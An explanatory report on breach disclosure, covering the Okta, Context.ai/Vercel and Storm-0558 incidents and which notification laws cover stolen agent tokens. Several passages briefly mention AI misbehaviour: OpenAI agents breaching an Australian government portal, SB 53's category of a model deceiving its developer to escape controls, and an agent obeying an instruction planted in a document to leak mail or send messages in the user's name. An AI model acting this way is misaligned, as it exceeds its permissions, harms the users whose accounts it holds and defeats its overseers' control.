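On 20 October 2023 Okta reported that the intruder had stolen data from fewer than 1% of its more than 18,000 customers. It later gave the number as 134, the customers whose support files the intruder had opened. On 28 November Okta told customers that the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. Okta discovered this after recreating the reports, according to Help Net Security's *Okta breach*.

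The list covered all customers of Okta's two main product lines, except some US government customers whose support ran on a separate system. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that the only contact details exposed for nearly 97% of the people on it were a name and an email address. The rest also had details exposed such as a phone number, a job role or the date of their last password change. An Okta spokesperson declined to tell The Record how many people this affected.

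Okta customers outside the 134 could therefore believe for 39 days that the breach had not affected them. Many people on the contact list were administrators who control their companies' logins, and about 6% of Okta's customers let administrators sign in without multi-factor authentication. A criminal with the list would know whom to send a fake login page.

The figure of 134 was the correct number of customers whose files the intruder had opened, but readers took it as the size of the whole breach. Okta could have avoided this by saying what the figure counted and that it was still checking what else the intruder had taken.

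### Context.ai, Vercel and a wrong timeline

In March 2026, Context.ai told only one customer about the intrusion. On 19 April, after information from Vercel had revealed the wider theft, the company began informing the users whose tokens the attacker had probably copied, according to its *Security Incident Response Statement*.

Vercel's most useful disclosure that day was the identifier of Context.ai's application at Google, which it published about seven hours before information about the attack's origin. Administrators at other organizations could search for the identifier in Google Workspace to see whether any employee had approved the application, even if they didn't know the product's name. Publishing it didn't help attackers, since it appears in every consent request.

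Vercel updated its bulletin six times in the first five days, adding victims and clarifying which credentials it meant. It also warned customers that deleting a project or an account would not cancel a stolen secret. But the bulletin gives no date for the attacker's first access, so outsiders had to estimate one.

Trend Micro's analysis originally put the first compromise in June 2024 and the length of the intrusion at 22 months, and overstated how many customers' secrets the attackers could read. On 21 April, after reading Context.ai's statement, Trend Micro corrected the start to February 2026 and the length to about two months. It also said the attackers could read only the secrets of teams whose access they had compromised.

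The error could have misdirected an investigation. On many plans, Google keeps application access logs for six months by default. An administrator who believed the intrusion had lasted 22 months would have assumed that most of the evidence was gone, when the logs should still have covered the whole intrusion.

Trend Micro shares the blame, because it could have left the date open. It does not explain where it got June 2024. The corrected article also contradicts itself about whether Vercel encrypted the variables that developers had not marked as sensitive, and it cites Vercel's chief executive for both answers. But within two days of Vercel's first bulletin, Trend Micro had put a correction at the top of the article, listed what had changed and apologised.

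### Warnings that victims took for spam

An accurate warning can also fail because recipients don't believe it. Microsoft began notifying organisations around 19 June 2023 and individuals around 4 July, using text messages, emails to recovery addresses and pop-ups in its authenticator app. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, some people told the FBI that they had disregarded the notifications as possible spam. The FBI then decided to contact every account owner it had identified.

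Congressman Don Bacon was one of Storm-0558's victims. The first message he noticed was an email prompting him to change his password. He thought it might be fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly. He learned that someone had been in his mailbox only when the FBI contacted him a month later. Changing the password would not have kept the group out, because the attackers were using forged tokens.

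Privacy rules slowed the warnings too. Attackers had taken data from some government employees' personal accounts, but Microsoft could not at first give the employees' names to their employers, and it recommended that the government obtain a warrant. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre went through a long and difficult process to identify victims before it could brief the most sensitive ones in person.

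An AI provider also had trouble reaching the right person. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

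### The Board's recommendations on disclosure

The Cyber Safety Review Board made seven recommendations on transparency and victim notification, mostly for cloud providers:

- Report every suspected attack by a foreign state to the US government, even if no law requires it.
- Tell customers and agencies what the company doesn't know as well as what it does.
- Correct significant errors in public statements promptly.
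- Publish all vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue, including those that customers don't have to fix themselves.
- Develop, with phone makers and the government, an alert that people recognise at once, like the "amber alerts" for missing children.
- Identify the most serious cases, check that the victims have received the warning, and tell them what to do next.
- Put victims in touch with the right government agencies and with each other.

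Following the recommendation to state unknowns would have improved most of the disclosures in the table with almost no extra work. A company that admits early that it doesn't know the cause may look incompetent, and its lawyers may worry about lawsuits. But Microsoft's later correction was more embarrassing than admitting in September 2023 that it didn't know the cause would have been. An alert on a phone's own system screen would help with the spam problem, but only if companies used it rarely and criminals could not imitate it.

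The US Department of Homeland Security disbanded the Board soon after its report. In January 2025 it dismissed all the members of its advisory boards, including the AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The department's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. MeriTalk reports that four Democratic senators later asked the department to revive the Board. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, also defended it as vital, though he thought the government could improve its original structure.

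The thefts at Salesloft, Context.ai and Klue all happened after the dismissal, so most of what is publicly known about them comes from what the companies and their customers chose to publish. Microsoft corrected its post only after repeated questions from the Board, and nobody in a similar position has publicly questioned Context.ai or Vercel.

Congress has considered replacements. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. It would not assign legal fault but could subpoena witnesses, whereas the old Board had to rely on voluntary cooperation. According to Johnson, the new board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, along with near misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain. A human's theft of tokens from an agent platform might therefore fall outside its main task.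 In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a separate bipartisan proposal in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

### Which laws would require a notice

No law discussed here was written with stolen agent credentials in mind, so whether a company must report such a theft depends on how each law defines an incident.

| Law | What a company must report | Does it cover stolen mailbox tokens? | Deadline |
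|---|---|---|---|
| California's data-breach law | Theft of listed kinds of personal information | Usually not the tokens themselves | 30 days, to the people affected |
| US securities rules | Incidents important to a listed company's investors | Yes, if the theft is important enough | Four business days after the company decides that it is |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Breaches of personal data that pose a risk to people | Probably | 72 hours, to the regulator |
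| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Significant incidents in listed industries | Probably, if the platform belongs to one | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller report |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | No | 15 days, to the state |

Every US state has a data-breach law. California's covers a person's name together with an item such as a social security number, a medical record or a bank account number with its access code. It also covers a username or email address together with a password, or a security question and answer, that would open an online account. An OAuth token opens an account, but it is neither a password nor a security answer. Wyoming's law lists some security tokens, but it is unclear whether these include OAuth tokens.

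If a thief copied a million mailbox tokens from an agent platform, and the platform couldn't show that the thief had opened any mailbox, California's law would probably not require the platform to tell anyone. If the thief did open a user's mailbox and found a tax form with her social security number, the law would cover that number. A business that owns or licenses the data must notify her, while a business that only stores the data must inform the owner. An agent platform that never kept a copy of her mail may not fit either description. The mail provider stores the form, but might not know that the requests to read it came from a thief.

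The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules define a cybersecurity incident broadly, as unauthorised activity on systems that a company owns or uses, so it can include a theft at a supplier. A listed company whose staff had connected their mailboxes to a breached agent platform might have to report the breach, and so might the platform if it were listed. Because the rules are meant to inform shareholders, companies have to report an incident only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company might therefore not have to report a theft that ruined a few hundred users.

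Investors can react strongly to the theft of data that breach laws don't protect. California's breach law doesn't cover names and email addresses without passwords, but Okta's shares fell by as much as 10% in premarket trading after it disclosed the theft of the contact list, according to Bloomberg's *Okta Says Hackers Stole Data for All Customer Support Users* (2023).

The EU's GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and a breach as a security failure that leads to, among other things, the loss or disclosure of that data or unauthorised access to it. A token stored under Ana's account is very likely personal data, even if nobody has used it. If the breach puts her at high risk, the company must notify the regulator and also tell her directly. It doesn't have to tell her if something such as encryption made the stolen data unreadable. A platform that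 handles data for a business customer must instead inform that customer, which then has to notify the regulator.

The 72-hour reporting limit starts when a company becomes aware of the breach. Trend Micro notes that the date Vercel became aware is therefore a matter for regulators. A company that misunderstands a breach, as Context.ai did in March, may take weeks to become aware of the part that affects people. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only when the risk is high.

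NIS2 mostly applies to companies above a certain size in listed industries, including cloud services. A hosted agent platform may count as a cloud service, but a small start-up may be exempt. An incident is significant if it could cause other people considerable damage, so a theft of tokens can be significant before there is proof that the thief has used them.

**AI incident laws.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train the largest AI models. Its four kinds of critical safety incident are:

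1. theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous uses or actions of a model
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

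Stealing 20 million tokens from an AI provider's database doesn't touch the model, so it fits none of these. The law also doesn't cover companies such as Context.ai, which builds agents but doesn't train the largest models.

The EU's AI Act comes slightly closer, because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include malfunctions of an AI system that lead to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. An agent that followed a planted instruction and leaked a mailbox might therefore count, but a break-in at the token store probably would not, because the AI system did not malfunction.

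Some proposed US federal laws would fill part of the gap. A House Republican's bill from June 2026 would make developers of advanced AI report cybersecurity breaches as well as safety failures to the government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July, which would also require incident reports. Ana would still not learn from a report to the government that someone had read her mail. Roll Call (2026) reported that another draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, which could affect SB 53.

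Even without new laws, employers can require by contract that an agent platform report any theft of stored credentials within a fixed time, whether or not anyone has used them. Individual users can't negotiate such terms, so they depend on the platform's own policy.

### What an agent platform's notice needs to contain

An ordinary breach notice lists the kinds of data that a company lost. For stolen agent credentials this is too little, because the harm happens at other companies and may continue after the notice. Ana needs something closer to this invented example:

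> Someone copied the permission that lets your agent use your mailbox. They could read and send your mail from 02:10 UTC on 3 March until 14:00 UTC on 5 March, when your mail provider cancelled the permission. According to your mail provider's records, they opened 212 messages, which are listed in your account, and sent none. Your calendar and files were also connected. We have found no sign that anyone used those permissions, and we have cancelled them too. We do not yet know how the intruder got in, and will write again by 12 March.

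The notice should list every service for which the thief held a working credential, with the credential's scopes, and separate these from the services the thief is known to have used. This distinction would have helped Okta's customers better understand the figure of 134. The platform can compile the list from its record of which program read which token, if it keeps one.

The time window in a notice has to run until the outside service stopped accepting the stolen token. If the platform deleted its own copy on 4 March but the mail provider didn't cancel the token until 5 March, the window ended on 5 March. If the logs begin on 1 March, the notice should give that as the earliest date the company can check, since the theft may have happened earlier.

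Describing what happened in the account is harder because both the thief and Ana's agent used it. The platform and the mail provider would have to compare their logs. If an instruction planted in a document misled the agent, the notice should name the document and list everything the agent did after reading it, including messages sent in Ana's name. She may have to warn the recipients.

The notice should give users steps that fit what was stolen. Changing the mailbox password would do little for Ana. She should replace any passwords or keys that appeared in the messages the attacker opened, look for forwarding rules she didn't create, and check in the mail provider's settings that the old connection is gone. The platform should also post the notice in its own application so that she can confirm that an email about it is genuine.

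Administrators and other companies need a separate technical notice with the application's identifier, the addresses the thief used and the platform's genuine addresses, because an employer can't search its own logs without them. Some people at risk will never have used the platform, such as Vercel's customers in April 2026 or the landlord whose bank details are in Ana's mail. The platform has no list of these people, so a public notice may be the only way to reach them.
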